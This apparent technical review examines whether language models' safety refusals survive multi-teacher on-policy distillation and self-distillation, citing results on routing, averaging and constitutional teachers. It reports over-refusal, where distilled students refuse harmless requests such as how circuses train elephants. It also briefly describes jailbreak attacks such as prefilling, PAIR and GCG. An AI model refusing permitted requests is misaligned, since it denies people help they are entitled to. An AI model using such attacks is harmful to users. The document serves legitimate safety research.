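Hard routing makes the student less safe than it was. If the coding teacher had kept the checkpoint's 60% refusal rate, routing this prompt to it would leave the student at 60%.

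Averaging is better with two teachers but gets worse as task teachers are added. A student trained this way that refuses 85% of the time writes the app the other 15%, rather than settling on a cautious compromise. Averaging also requires every teacher to score every answer, so ten teachers need about ten times as much scoring as one.

The last row uses the weights from Sun and colleagues' method, TrustMOPD:

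$$w_{k,t}=\frac{(\rho_{k,t}/\mu_k)^{7}}{\sum_j(\rho_{j,t}/\mu_j)^{7}}$$

The quantity $\rho_{k,t}$ measures how far teacher $k$'s preferences among possible next tokens have moved from those of the teachers' shared starting checkpoint. Dividing by $\mu_k$, the teacher's average movement on a sample of prompts, makes the teachers comparable. In the example, the safety teacher's log-odds of refusing have moved by 3.49 and the coding teacher's by 0.81. If both have the same $\mu_k$, the seventh power turns this ratio of 4.3 into about 27,000, and the safety teacher gets nearly all the weight.

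This would work for refusals if the task teachers have changed little on harmful requests. But the weights depend on the size of a change, not its direction. If the coding teacher had dropped to refusing 1% of the time, it would have moved further than the safety teacher and received 93% of the weight, and the student would refuse about 2% of the time. The weights also depend on calibration. If the safety teacher's average movement were five times the coding teacher's, its weight in the original example would fall to 26% and the student would refuse 67% of the time.

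Sun and colleagues tested the method with teachers for mathematics, code and instruction following, but none for safety. On a training set in which most prompts needed two skills, their student closed 98.0% of the gap between the starting student and the specialists. The best alternative, random weights, closed 54.5%. They left out hard routing because the mixed prompts had no single correct label, so we don't know how much it would have lost. When prompts combined code with instructions about the answer, the method gave the two relevant teachers a combined 75% of the weight, compared with 67% under a plain average.

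ROAD MOPD, which uses the other teachers as critics of the routed one, would help less here because its multiplier can shrink the coding teacher's correction but not reverse it.

### Two teachers with reliable labels

In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) directly tested routing prompts between a safety teacher and a task teacher. They started with a model that had gained a skill in fine-tuning but lost many of its refusals, and tried to restore the refusals without losing the skill. The safety teacher was the model before fine-tuning, and it received prompts from a safety dataset. The task teacher was the fine-tuned model, which received ordinary task prompts and was also the student's starting point.

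The published algorithm computes the loss on stored examples and, despite the title, has no step in which the student writes an answer. The study is therefore better evidence about routing than about on-policy training.

In the main ablation, the researchers repaired Llama-2-7B, which had learned to turn questions into database queries. The task score is the share of queries that exactly matched the reference, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of 700 harmful prompts on which the attack succeeded. The researchers trained the model with a minimal prompt template and tested it with both that template and its native chat template.

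| Model | Task score, minimal | ASR, minimal | Task score, chat | ASR, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.000 | 18.6 | 0.000 | 1.7 |
| Damaged model | 0.603 | 62.7 | 0.600 | 26.6 |
| Student of both teachers | 0.607 | 20.1 | 0.617 | 2.4 |
| Student of the safety teacher and a clean task teacher | 0.692 | 25.3 | 0.667 | 2.4 |
| Student of the safety teacher alone | 0.563 | 23.0 | 0.536 | 1.9 |

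The safety teacher alone restored most of the refusals, but the student lost some of its skill. Adding the damaged model as a task teacher recovered the skill without making the student noticeably less safe. The damaged model complied with most harmful requests in the minimal template, but prompts were assigned to teachers by label, so it didn't receive those requests. The experiment included no harmful requests written as database tasks, which would have gone to the damaged model.

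A clean task teacher, trained only on task data, gave the best task score. Surprisingly, the student trained with it had an attack success rate in the minimal template 5.2 points higher than the student trained with the damaged teacher. The student began as a copy of the damaged teacher, so training on that teacher's prompts changed it very little at first. The clean teacher changed it from the first step and may have interfered with the safety teacher's training. The difference may also be due to chance. In another experiment, the attack success rate was 2.4% with 1,500 training examples, 9.3% with 3,250 and 1.8% with 6,500, which suggests that single runs can differ by several points.

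### Whether the refusals hold in another template

Guo and colleagues also repaired a Llama-2 model in its chat template and tested it in three templates. The repaired model complied with 2.4% of harmful requests in the chat template, 0.9% in a custom one and 19.7% in the minimal one. It had closely copied its safety teacher, the original model, whose rates were 1.7%, 0.9% and 18.6%. Guo and colleagues describe the repair as conditional on the prompt, but the weakness in the minimal template came from the teacher, so the obvious remedy would be a better safety teacher.

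The choice of training template mattered more when the damage and the repair used different ones. For a model damaged in the chat template, repair in the same template with the full training set cut the chat-template attack success rate from 62.1% to 1.8%. Repair in the minimal template cut it only to 26.0%.

Training in one format mainly affected responses in that format, as in Budathoki and colleagues' experiments. A developer who wants refusals to hold in coding prompts should therefore add harmful requests written as coding tasks to the safety dataset. Such training could increase over-refusal, which Guo and colleagues did not measure.

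### Two teachers for every prompt

Routing can't separate goals that apply to the same answer. A reply to a question about medicines should be both helpful and harmless, whichever dataset the question came from. In *SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a helpful teacher and a harmless teacher both score every answer.

Wang and colleagues train two teachers from the same model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. For one teacher, they weight helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3, and for the other they reverse the weights. The student then generates its own answers and learns to match the average of the two teachers' probabilities at each token. To save compute, they approximate that average with 16 tokens. They also keep a reward in the student's loss that weights both goals equally.

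The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B from an ablation that used 32 tokens. The scores come from reward models, and higher is better.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with both rewards | 4.990 | 6.006 | 5.498 |
| Helpful teacher | 5.153 | 5.848 | 5.500 |
| Harmless teacher | 4.865 | 6.179 | 5.522 |
| Student, distillation only | 5.011 | 6.077 | 5.544 |
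| Student, distillation and reward | 5.099 | 6.178 | 5.639 |

With distillation alone, the student scored between its teachers on both measures and lost about 30% of the harmless teacher's advantage over the helpful one. The student matched the harmless teacher only when Wang and colleagues added the reward, so distillation by itself did not fully preserve harmlessness.

These scores are weak evidence about refusals because Wang and colleagues did not measure refusal, attack success or over-refusal. They also used the same reward models for training and testing, so the student may have learned to exploit those models.

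The distillation uses forward KL, which averages over the teachers' choices, because it encourages the student to keep every token to which either teacher assigns high probability. This is useful when one teacher supplies the format of an answer and the other supplies its content. It is less useful when one teacher would refuse and the other would comply, because the student should then keep only one teacher's opening.

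### Transferring only what each teacher learned

Averaging also mixes in whatever a teacher inherited from the model it was built on. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Composing What Each Teacher Learned*, propose delta distillation, which transfers only the change that each teacher's own training produced. It works on logits, the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities:

$$z_{\text{target}}=z_A+\sum_i\,(z_{T_i}-z_{B_i})$$

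Here $z_A$ are the logits of the student before distillation, $z_{T_i}$ are those of teacher $i$, and $z_{B_i}$ are those of the base model that teacher was trained from. If a teacher started from the student's checkpoint, $z_{B_i}$ equals $z_A$. With hard routing, the target is then that teacher's logits, so delta distillation changes nothing in the usual MOPD pipeline.

The method does matter when several teachers score the same prompt, because it adds their changes instead of averaging them. In the app example, the student starts with log-odds of refusing of 0.41. The safety teacher adds 3.49 and the coding teacher subtracts 0.81, so the target refusal rate is 96%, higher than with either kind of averaging. But small losses of refusal in many specialists would add up. With nine task teachers that each subtract 0.81, the target refusal rate is only 3%.

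Delta distillation could also discard refusals from a borrowed safety teacher, because it transfers only the difference between the teacher and its base model. If the teacher refuses a request 98% of the time but its base model already refused it 95% of the time, the target for this student refuses 79% of the time. However, the method would protect the student's refusals from a borrowed mathematics teacher whose base model had never learned to refuse.

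Xu and colleagues tested mathematics, science and instruction following, but not safety. When three teachers scored each answer, the delta student averaged 26.19% across five benchmarks, while a student that learned from the teachers' full outputs averaged 24.24%. Both were well below the teachers, which scored between 39% and 50% on their own. When each batch mixed prompts from all domains and each prompt went to one teacher, the two methods differed by only 0.62 points.

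### A drift that the average loss hides

Even if every prompt goes to the right teacher, the student can drift towards one teacher's kind of response. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) found this drift in *Behavior Leverage Imbalance in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*. Their student had to choose between calling a tool, such as a flight search, and answering directly, which resembles the choice between refusing and complying. They trained one teacher on tool calls and another on direct answers, both from Qwen3.5-9B, and distilled them into a student that started from the same model.

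After distillation, the student called tools in 91.4% of the cases that needed them, up from 68.5%. But it also called tools in 13.7% of the cases that needed a direct answer, up from 7.2%. Overall accuracy rose from 80.7% to 88.9%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the increase in unnecessary calls.

The training statistics didn't reveal the problem either. The tool examples supplied 0.87 times as many tokens as the direct answers, and their average divergence per token was 0.88 times as high. Shen and colleagues' explanation was that the token that opens a tool call determines everything after it, while most words in a direct answer affect only a phrase. They reduced the unnecessary calls to 9.0% by limiting the loss on tokens where student and teacher differed most.

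In a revised version of the paper, *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen and colleagues traced part of the drift more specifically to their loss, which covered only the teacher's 32 most probable tokens to save compute. When a prompt needed a direct answer, the direct-answer teacher usually gave the tool-call token too little probability to be among those 32, so the loss had no term that could directly make the student less likely to call a tool. When a prompt needed a tool, the tool teacher's list included the token, and training made the student more likely to call one.

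The 32 tokens held 99.99% of the teacher's probability, so the approximation looked harmless. The table shows the results of changing it. The figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs except for the starting model.

| Model | Unnecessary tool calls | Needed tool calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 7.2 | 68.5 |
| Teacher's top 32 tokens | 14.2 | 91.5 |
| Tool-call token added throughout direct answers | 3.7 | 79.1 |
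| Top 32 tokens of both teacher and student | 7.4 | 87.0 |

Adding an unrelated token of similar probability left unnecessary calls at 13.3%, so the choice of token mattered, not just the number of tokens. Using the student's top tokens as well made each training step 16% slower. It also cut unnecessary calls on Llama-3.1-8B from 28.8% to 11.1%, though the model again made fewer needed calls.

### From tool calls to refusals

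Shen and colleagues say they did not test refusal and helpfulness teachers together, but their results give reason to check how an MOPD loss treats the opening of a reply. If the student often uses a compliant opening that is not among the safety teacher's top tokens, the loss may not correct it directly, while the task teachers keep reinforcing it on harmless prompts.

Full-vocabulary losses avoid this gap, as do losses computed on the token the student generated or on the student's most probable tokens. Guo and colleagues use the teacher's top 50 tokens, but they pool all the others into one extra term, so the loss still penalizes a student that puts too much probability on them.

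The direction of any drift is hard to predict. On a coding prompt, the coding teacher's top tokens may not include "I can't", so the loss might also fail to correct a student that has started to refuse harmless requests. Refusals resemble tool calls more than direct answers do, because they tend to open with a few stock phrases, so by analogy the student could drift towards over-refusal. But the effect may be weaker in both directions, because a tool call depends on one special token, while refusing or complying can begin in many ways.

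In their original experiments, Shen and colleagues measured abstention more directly, using a test with questions that the model should say it cannot answer. Accuracy on those questions fell from 68.1% to 52.9% after distillation. Limiting the largest token losses didn't help, with accuracy at 49.7%. Neither teacher specialised in abstention, so this resembles a pipeline with no specialist trained to abstain.

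A developer could watch for this drift by tracking the probability that the student opens with a refusal, separately for harmful safety prompts, harmful coding prompts and harmless coding prompts. In the original tool experiment, the equivalent measure ranked the four training methods in the same order as their rates of unnecessary calls, but the average loss did not.

The developer would also have to grade complete answers, because a student might open with a refusal and then write the app anyway. Something similar happened when Shen and colleagues corrected the tool-call token only at the first position. The student made its tool calls later in the answer instead.

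## Can a model act as its own safety teacher?

A developer may not need a separate safety specialist. Many models that comply with a harmful request will refuse it if a preceding instruction tells them to, so they already have the ability to refuse. On-policy self-distillation trains a model to refuse such requests without the instruction.

The developer freezes a copy of the model to serve as the teacher. The student answers a harmful prompt with no added instruction. The teacher then receives the same prompt, preceded by a safety instruction, and scores the student's answer, as in any on-policy distillation. If the training works, the student behaves as though the instruction were always there.

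Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call their version OPSA in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. For harmful prompts, they tell the teacher that the request is harmful and that it may only refuse. For harmless prompts, they tell it that the request is safe and that it must not refuse. Because these instructions include the developer's label, the teacher doesn't have to determine whether a request is harmful. The student gets no label and has to learn the distinction.

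### Why a close teacher should disturb other skills less

The distillation loss has no gradient where student and teacher give every token the same probability. A frozen copy of the student with an extra instruction matches the student on most tokens, so most of the student's behavior stays unchanged. An unrelated teacher also differs from the student in vocabulary and style of reasoning, and the student learns those differences along with the refusals. This may be why Ma and colleagues' unrelated mathematics teacher did so badly.

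ThinkSafe, published by Lee and colleagues earlier in 2026, already used the model as its own teacher, but off-policy. The model writes refusals under a safety instruction, a filter removes the unsafe ones, and ordinary fine-tuning then teaches the model to reproduce the rest without the instruction. Fu and colleagues argue that this still damages the model unnecessarily, because fine-tuning trains it on every token of a stored answer, including tokens unrelated to refusing.

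Suppose the student and teacher both open a sentence with "So" half the time and "Okay" the other half. On-policy distillation doesn't change these probabilities. Fine-tuning on a stored answer that opens with "So" makes "So" more likely. These changes mostly cancel out across many stored answers, but the student sees the same answer to the same prompt in every epoch, so it also learns some of these accidental choices.

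### The tokens that decide

Fu and colleagues measured where a safety instruction changes a model's predictions. They took 500 answers that Qwen3-0.6B had written to harmful prompts and, at each position, compared the model's probabilities with those of a copy given the instruction. The divergence was highest in the first 10 tokens and had fallen off by about the 30th. Tokens such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and formatting marks that open a title or a bold heading, also had high divergence wherever they appeared. These are often called safety-critical tokens, because the choice between refusing and complying depends on them.

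After training, the OPSA student was closer to the instructed copy than the ThinkSafe student was, especially at these tokens. This comparison favours OPSA because its training minimises almost exactly the divergence being measured. The result therefore mostly shows that the training worked as intended, and does less to explain why the resulting model is safer.

### Choosing the instruction

A model is a weak safety teacher if the instruction does little to make its answers safer, so Fu and colleagues measure the teacher flip rate before training. This is the share of harmful prompts that the frozen model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it. If a model answers 80 of 100 harmful prompts unsafely, and the instruction makes 60 of those 80 answers safe, the flip rate is 60%.

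They had another language model write 30 candidate instructions, then trained students with three of them, which had low, medium and high flip rates. The table lists the results in that order, in percent. The harmful requests come from HarmBench, and the harmless ones come from WildBenign, the harmless part of the WildJailbreak collection.

| Model | Flip rate | Harmful replies after training | Harmless requests refused after training |
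|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11 / 71 / 78 | 73.0 / 11.4 / 5.1 | 0.3 / 24.8 / 23.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19 / 58 / 66 | 41.9 / 15.9 / 9.3 | 0.0 / 8.8 / 19.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9 / 35 / 54 | 75.8 / 40.1 / 34.7 | 4.1 / 16.6 / 16.5 |

A higher flip rate went with fewer harmful replies in every model. Three instructions provide only weak evidence for an exact ranking, but the gap between the weakest instruction and the other two is very large.

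Over-refusal rose sharply between the weakest instruction and the stronger ones, as the last column shows. This contradicts the claim that it did not rise along with the flip rate. The flip rate doesn't measure over-refusal because it counts only harmful prompts, so an instruction that made the model refuse everything would get the best possible score.

### What OPSA achieved

The main experiment used about 40,000 prompts from SafeChain, a dataset whose original answers came from a larger reasoning model. Fu and colleagues trained five reasoning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in three ways: on SafeChain's original answers, with ThinkSafe, and with OPSA. The table gives the published scores as percentages, averaged over the five models.

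| Training | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

On average, OPSA was the safest and lost the least reasoning ability, but refusals of harmless requests rose tenfold. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception to the averages, refusing 20.8% of WildBenign prompts after OPSA, compared with 7.6% after ThinkSafe.

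Much of OPSA's advantage in reasoning comes from one programming test, HumanEval, where it beat ThinkSafe by 8.7 points on average. Its advantage on the two mathematics tests was 0.9 and 1.5 points. Qwen3-8B's HumanEval score rose from 82.9% before any safety training to 93.3% after OPSA. Learning to refuse is unlikely to have made the model a better programmer, so HumanEval scores probably also depend on something else, such as the length or format of the answers.

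Fu and colleagues also tested prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model has to continue. Off-policy training should leave a model vulnerable to this attack, since a safe teacher never writes such an opening. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

| Model | Before | ThinkSafe (off-policy) | OPSA (on-policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
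| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.2 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 26.6 | 8.2 | 0.4 |

The on-policy students recovered from a compliant opening more often in all five models, as the theory predicts. But the off-policy students learned most of this ability too, even though their training text contained only the teacher's own openings. The theory seems to be right about which method is better but to underestimate how well off-policy training works.

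OPSA did less well against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. Against PAIR, it was worse than ThinkSafe in three of the five models. A low average success rate for attacks can also be misleading. Human-written jailbreak templates succeeded against the OPSA version of Qwen3-8B only 0.7% of the time, but at least one template worked for 61.6% of the harmful tasks.

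### Training on 2% of the tokens

In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) identify two sources of waste in this kind of training. First, if the student has written a long stretch of harmful text, even an instructed teacher tends to continue it, so the teacher's scores late in the answer are unreliable. Second, most of the divergence between teacher and student is unrelated to safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total divergence, and the researchers classified 71% of those tokens as irrelevant to safety, such as where the teacher preferred "handle" to "approach".

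EOPSA addresses the first problem by limiting the length of the student's answers during training. Every 50 steps, the researchers let the teacher take over from the student after 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens and measure how often the completed answer is safe. They then set the limit to the longest length at which at least 75% of the answers are safe. In their main run, the limit rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens after 50 steps.

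To address the second problem, EOPSA compares the student's most probable next token with the teacher's at every position and keeps only the pairs that suggest a decision about safety, about 2% of tokens. These pairs show a change such as "Then" to "But" or a shift from carrying out the task to checking it, or they contain a word about risk or refusal. Another language model produces the word lists used to identify them by sorting examples before training begins.

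The next table averages Liu and colleagues' results across Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. Defence success is the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely, which equals 100% minus the attack success rate.

| Training | Defence success | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 57.0 | 0.9 | 68.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 81.0 | 3.2 | 66.4 |
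| OPSA | 92.9 | 9.9 | 66.4 |
| EOPSA | 95.1 | 9.0 | 67.6 |

In this second laboratory's experiment, OPSA is still much safer than ThinkSafe, but it no longer reasons better, and it now refuses three times as many harmless requests as ThinkSafe does. The tests, most of the models and the training differ from those in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Fu and colleagues updated all of the model's weights for ThinkSafe, whereas Liu and colleagues used ThinkSafe's released settings. The original ThinkSafe results came from LoRA.

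Liu and colleagues also tested 100 harmful prompts with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request so that the model starts its reply with a compliant phrase. Qwen3-4B resisted 79% of these attacks before training, 63% after OPSA, 83% after EOPSA and 88% after ThinkSafe. In contrast to the prefilling results, OPSA seems to have made this model easier to attack at the tokens OPSA is meant to protect.

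#### Are the other tokens really irrelevant?

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on one category of token at a time. Before training, the model's defence success was 54.4%, and its average score on one mathematics test and one coding test was 62.3%.

| Tokens used in training | Tokens per answer | Defence success | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from doing the task to checking it | 0.45 | 89.3 | 62.1 |
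| Words about risk or refusal | 1.14 | 83.9 | 61.9 |
| Turns such as "But" | 0.33 | 78.0 | 62.2 |
| Same top choice in teacher and student | 115.17 | 79.3 | 60.5 |
| Other differences in wording | 7.13 | 79.1 | 60.7 |
| Grammatical words and punctuation | 1.79 | 75.6 | 61.0 |

The first three rows are the categories that EOPSA keeps, and training on them harmed mathematics and coding performance less. But training on the categories it discards also raised defence success by 21 to 25 points, and two of those three raised it slightly more than turns such as "But" did. Training on commas and prepositions can evidently transfer much of a teacher's safety behaviour, which fits Tang and Yen's finding that a disposition can pass through ordinary words.

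The filter could also discard an important correction. In the earlier two-token example, refusing is the most probable choice for both student and teacher, so EOPSA would classify the opening token as "same top choice" and exclude it. The student would then get no correction at the opening, even though it complies 40% of the time. It could still learn to switch to a refusal later in the answer.

### Refreshing the teacher

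By the end of training, the student was at least as safe as its frozen teacher, so a newer teacher might help. Liu and colleagues replaced the teacher with the current student, again with the instruction in front, every 100 steps of a 200-step run. Defence success rose from 83.48% to 91.61%, but the average for reasoning and coding fell from 60.49% to 55.44%. That run used neither the token filter nor the length limit. With both of these and a fixed teacher, the same model reached 91.15% on safety and 61.73% on reasoning, so updating the teacher gave almost no safety benefit that the filter and length limit couldn't provide with less harm to reasoning.

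A refreshed teacher applies the instruction to a model that has already learned its effects. Suppose the instruction adds 1 to the log-odds of a cautious phrase that the original model uses 10% of the time. The first teacher then uses it 23% of the time. If the student matches that and becomes the new teacher, the instruction adds another 1, and the phrase appears 45% of the time. Refusals of harmful requests grow the same way, and so does every side effect of the instruction.

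### A teacher that refuses almost everything

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, create the teacher without an instruction. They calculate the model's refusal direction, much as Budathoki and colleagues did, and add it to the frozen copy's activations at one layer throughout the answer. The resulting teacher refused between 96.5% and 100% of 805 harmless requests, depending on the model, and would not say who Larry Page is.

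A student that matched this teacher everywhere would be useless, so Li and colleagues train on only 100 harmful prompts and restrict the loss to 50 vocabulary tokens. To choose the tokens, they have the teacher write refusals to harmless prompts and count which tokens it favours most strongly compared with the original model. These include "Sorry", "illegal" and "harmful".

The students refused between 1.2% and 4.0% of the same harmless requests, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% before training. The training data did not teach them to keep answering harmless requests, so they must have relied on a distinction the original model already made between harmful and harmless ones. The training was also very short, at 25 batches of four prompts. But Li and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they could have missed some over-refusal.

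All four models began with low attack success rates. The average over seven tests fell from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.87% to 0.91% for Qwen3-4B. It fell less for Llama-3.2-3B (5.26% to 4.06%) and hardly at all for Llama-3-8B (3.75% to 3.54%). General ability stayed within a point of its starting level when the models always chose their most probable token. With random sampling, Llama-3.2-3B's mathematics score dropped from 35.4% to 23.8%.

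Restricting the loss to the 50 tokens protected other skills. With the full vocabulary, the average score for mathematics and coding was 0.4 to 3.9 points lower. But the method depends heavily on which tokens are chosen. When Li and colleagues took them from the original model's answers instead of the steered teacher's, the list filled up with paragraph breaks, and the attack success rate against Llama-3-8B on one test rose from 1% to 75%.

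The restricted loss also has an odd mathematical property. The "+1" that drops out of the gradient over the full vocabulary does not drop out over 50 tokens. For a token with student probability $p$ and teacher probability $q$, the remaining term and its derivative are

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q},\qquad \ln\frac{p}{q}+1$$

so the term is smallest at $p=q/e$, about 37% of the teacher's probability, and not at $p=q$. In the two-token example with only "refuse" on the list, this loss would pull the student's refusals down from 60% towards 36%. It would still raise a refusal word that the student hardly ever uses, which is probably the usual case once an answer has begun to comply. The measured attack success rates fell on average, so the downward pull did not dominate in these experiments. It could matter more for a student that already refuses most of the time.

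### When caution spreads to the whole answer

Tests of reasoning and over-refusal can miss another kind of damage. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text. The teacher was a copy of the model with a constitution in its prompt, a written set of safety principles with separate advice for high-risk and low-risk requests.

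The student's safety score on VLSBench, a test of hazards in images, rose from 68.6% to 99.5%. But in direct comparisons on BeaverTails-V, judges preferred its answers to the original model's for helpfulness only 25% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Its answers had become shorter and more alike. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and criticised them, while the student opened by saying it couldn't help.

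The student's answers overlapped very little with the constitution's text, so it had not copied the wording. Wen and colleagues trace the problem to the teacher, whose own answers became short and cautious once it had the constitution. Reverse KL then made the problem worse by penalising the student for longer answers that this teacher would be unlikely to write.

They formalise this in the same terms as gradient conflict. If safety and expressiveness are directions in the model's representations with a negative cosine $\rho$, a gain in safety reduces expressiveness by $|\rho|$ times that gain. At a cosine of −0.5, gaining two units of safety reduces expressiveness by one unit. They assume the negative cosine instead of deriving it, so the formalism describes the collapse more than it explains it.

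Two alternatives failed. Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain kept helpfulness at 46% but removed nearly all of the safety gain on BeaverTails-V. Reinforcement learning achieved about the same safety there with no loss of helpfulness, but it reduced the model's compliance with safe requests on another test from 95.0% to 51.8%.

Wen and colleagues first repair the teacher by fine-tuning it on a mixture of answers that follow the constitution and answers that preserve its normal range of expression. They then distil from it with the constitution in its prompt. They report that this improved both safety and helpfulness over the methods they compared it with, in three models. However, it loses some of the convenience of self-distillation, because the developer once again has to train a teacher.

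The four teams don't agree on which divergence to use. Li and colleagues found that reverse KL preserved mathematics and coding better, while Liu and colleagues got their best results for both safety and reasoning with forward KL. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, forward KL gave the fewest harmful replies but the most over-refusal, and they settled on an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL. The teachers also differ, so a developer would have to test the choice of divergence again for each teacher.

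### Restoring safety last or protecting it throughout

None of these experiments measures whether safety survives when MOPD merges several specialists into one student. The OPSA, EOPSA and SafeSteer experiments each add safety to a single existing model and then check that reasoning survives. They don't apply the methods during such a merge, or to a student that has just come out of one. Wen and colleagues' pilot study mixed safety data with general data, but every teaching signal came from one model.

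The nearest case is DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which had already been distilled for reasoning. OPSA cut harmful replies from 54.8% to 8.8% in the 8-billion-parameter version, and EOPSA raised the 7-billion-parameter version's defence success from 45.2% to 96.1%. Self-distillation can therefore make a model much safer after reasoning distillation, though some of these models had few refusals to restore.

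A developer could run such a step after the merge. Training in other domains would then no longer hold the student's refusal rate below its teacher's. But the student would also no longer have teachers for mathematics and coding. Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning average fell by 3.7 points under OPSA, which is as large as many of the gains developers hope to get from a merge.

Restoring safety last also requires that the merged model can still refuse when told to. Fu and colleagues warn that models whose safety knowledge has been overwritten may benefit less, and their results are consistent with this. In R1-Distill-1.5B, the strongest instruction had a flip rate of only 54%, and the model still gave harmful replies 32% of the time after the full OPSA training. A developer could measure the merged student's flip rate before deciding whether it can teach itself or needs an older checkpoint as its teacher.

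This safety training has to come last, because Shang and colleagues' results suggest that further training on harmless tasks could undo much of it. None of the three methods' main experiments includes such further training. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, on-policy training made refusals last longer only when the teacher had safety built into its pretraining. An instructed copy of the same model is probably more like their ordinary safety-trained teacher, which gave no lasting protection.

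Repeating the safety step after every update would take little data. EOPSA needs 200 batches of 32 prompts, and SafeSteer needs 100 prompts in all. But this works only for a developer who controls all the later training. Someone who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on their own data is unlikely to repeat the step.

Self-distillation could also help protect refusals throughout the merge, so that the developer doesn't have to rely on a final repair. The first-stage checkpoint, given a safety instruction, could replace the safety specialist. For the request to write a spying app, the developer could add the instruction to the coding teacher's prompt, and the teacher would then refuse in a style close to its other answers. No one seems to have tried this, and it would make routing errors more harmful. A trained safety specialist might properly answer the 500 or so harmless coding prompts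 that the classifier misrouted in the earlier example, but a teacher instructed only to refuse would reject them all and so train the merged model to over-refuse.

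## Do constraints survive in distilled control policies for robots and vehicles?

A driving simulator records every collision, so researchers who distil control policies can count many violations without a language model to grade the behaviour. They have mostly distilled from one teacher at a time, not from a safety specialist alongside several task specialists, so their results apply to MOPD only by analogy.

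### A limit on expected cost

A constrained control problem combines the bound on expected cost described earlier with a goal, which is to earn as much reward as possible:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]\le b$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $b$ is the limit. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses this form, with later rewards and costs discounted, for simulated robots that must reach a target without touching hazards. A common way to solve the problem is to subtract the cost times a multiplier $\lambda$ from the reward, and raise $\lambda$ while the cost is over the limit.

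Unlike its teacher, a student that imitates a safe policy is trained to minimise the average difference between its actions and the teacher's. This average can be small even when the student makes errors in the few states where they could violate the safety limit.

Suppose that leaving the road costs 1, and that the limit is 0.05 per drive of 1,000 steps. One drive in ten includes a sharp bend, where for ten steps the car has to steer by at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. The teacher steers by 0.6 there. A student that copies the teacher perfectly everywhere else but steers by only 0.45 in the bend has an average error of

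$$\frac{0.1\times10\times0.15}{1000}=0.00015$$

and leaves the road in 10% of drives, twice the limit. A student that wobbles by 0.05 at every step has an average error more than 300 times as large, but it steers by at least 0.55 in the bend and stays on the road. The opening token of the refusal in the earlier 200-token example plays the same role as the bend.

### Copying a safe teacher on new tasks

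A student also has to act safely on tasks it never trained on. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that learning to do this can be inherently harder than learning to perform new tasks without regard to safety.

For example, suppose a drone must fly to either of two targets that lie close together behind the same forbidden area. A teacher policy that ignores the area flies almost the same straight line to each. A safe teacher might pass to the left for one target and to the right for the other, so a small change in the task requires a large change in the flight path. A student trained only on flights to one target can easily extrapolate the straight line to the other, but not the detour.

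Slutzky and colleagues measure this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the best controller and the change in the task that caused it. They analyse a simple system in which the next state is $Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t$, where $x_t$ is the current state, $u_t$ the control and $w_t$ a disturbance. A matrix $Q$ defines the task by setting the penalty for each deviation of the state from zero, and a fixed matrix $R$ sets the penalty for control effort. The best control is a matrix $K(Q)$ times the state. The unsafe controller maximises the average reward, while the safe one maximises the reward under the worst disturbance of limited total size. Under certain conditions,

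$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,(2+4\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert)}\ \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how nearly $A$, $B$ and $R$ reach their extremes in the same direction.

The factor in front can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be less than 1, and then the theorem doesn't show that the safe controller is more sensitive. In one of the paper's simulations, with $\lVert B\rVert=0.5$, $\lVert R^{-1}\rVert=1$ and $\alpha=0.9$, the factor is $0.243/\lVert A\rVert$. It is about 4.9 when $\lVert A\rVert$ is 0.05, and it falls below 1 once $\lVert A\rVert$ exceeds 0.243. It grows for small $\lVert A\rVert$ mainly because such a system quickly returns to rest by itself, so the unsafe controller needs to act very little whatever the task. In the simulations, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive,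 even in random systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

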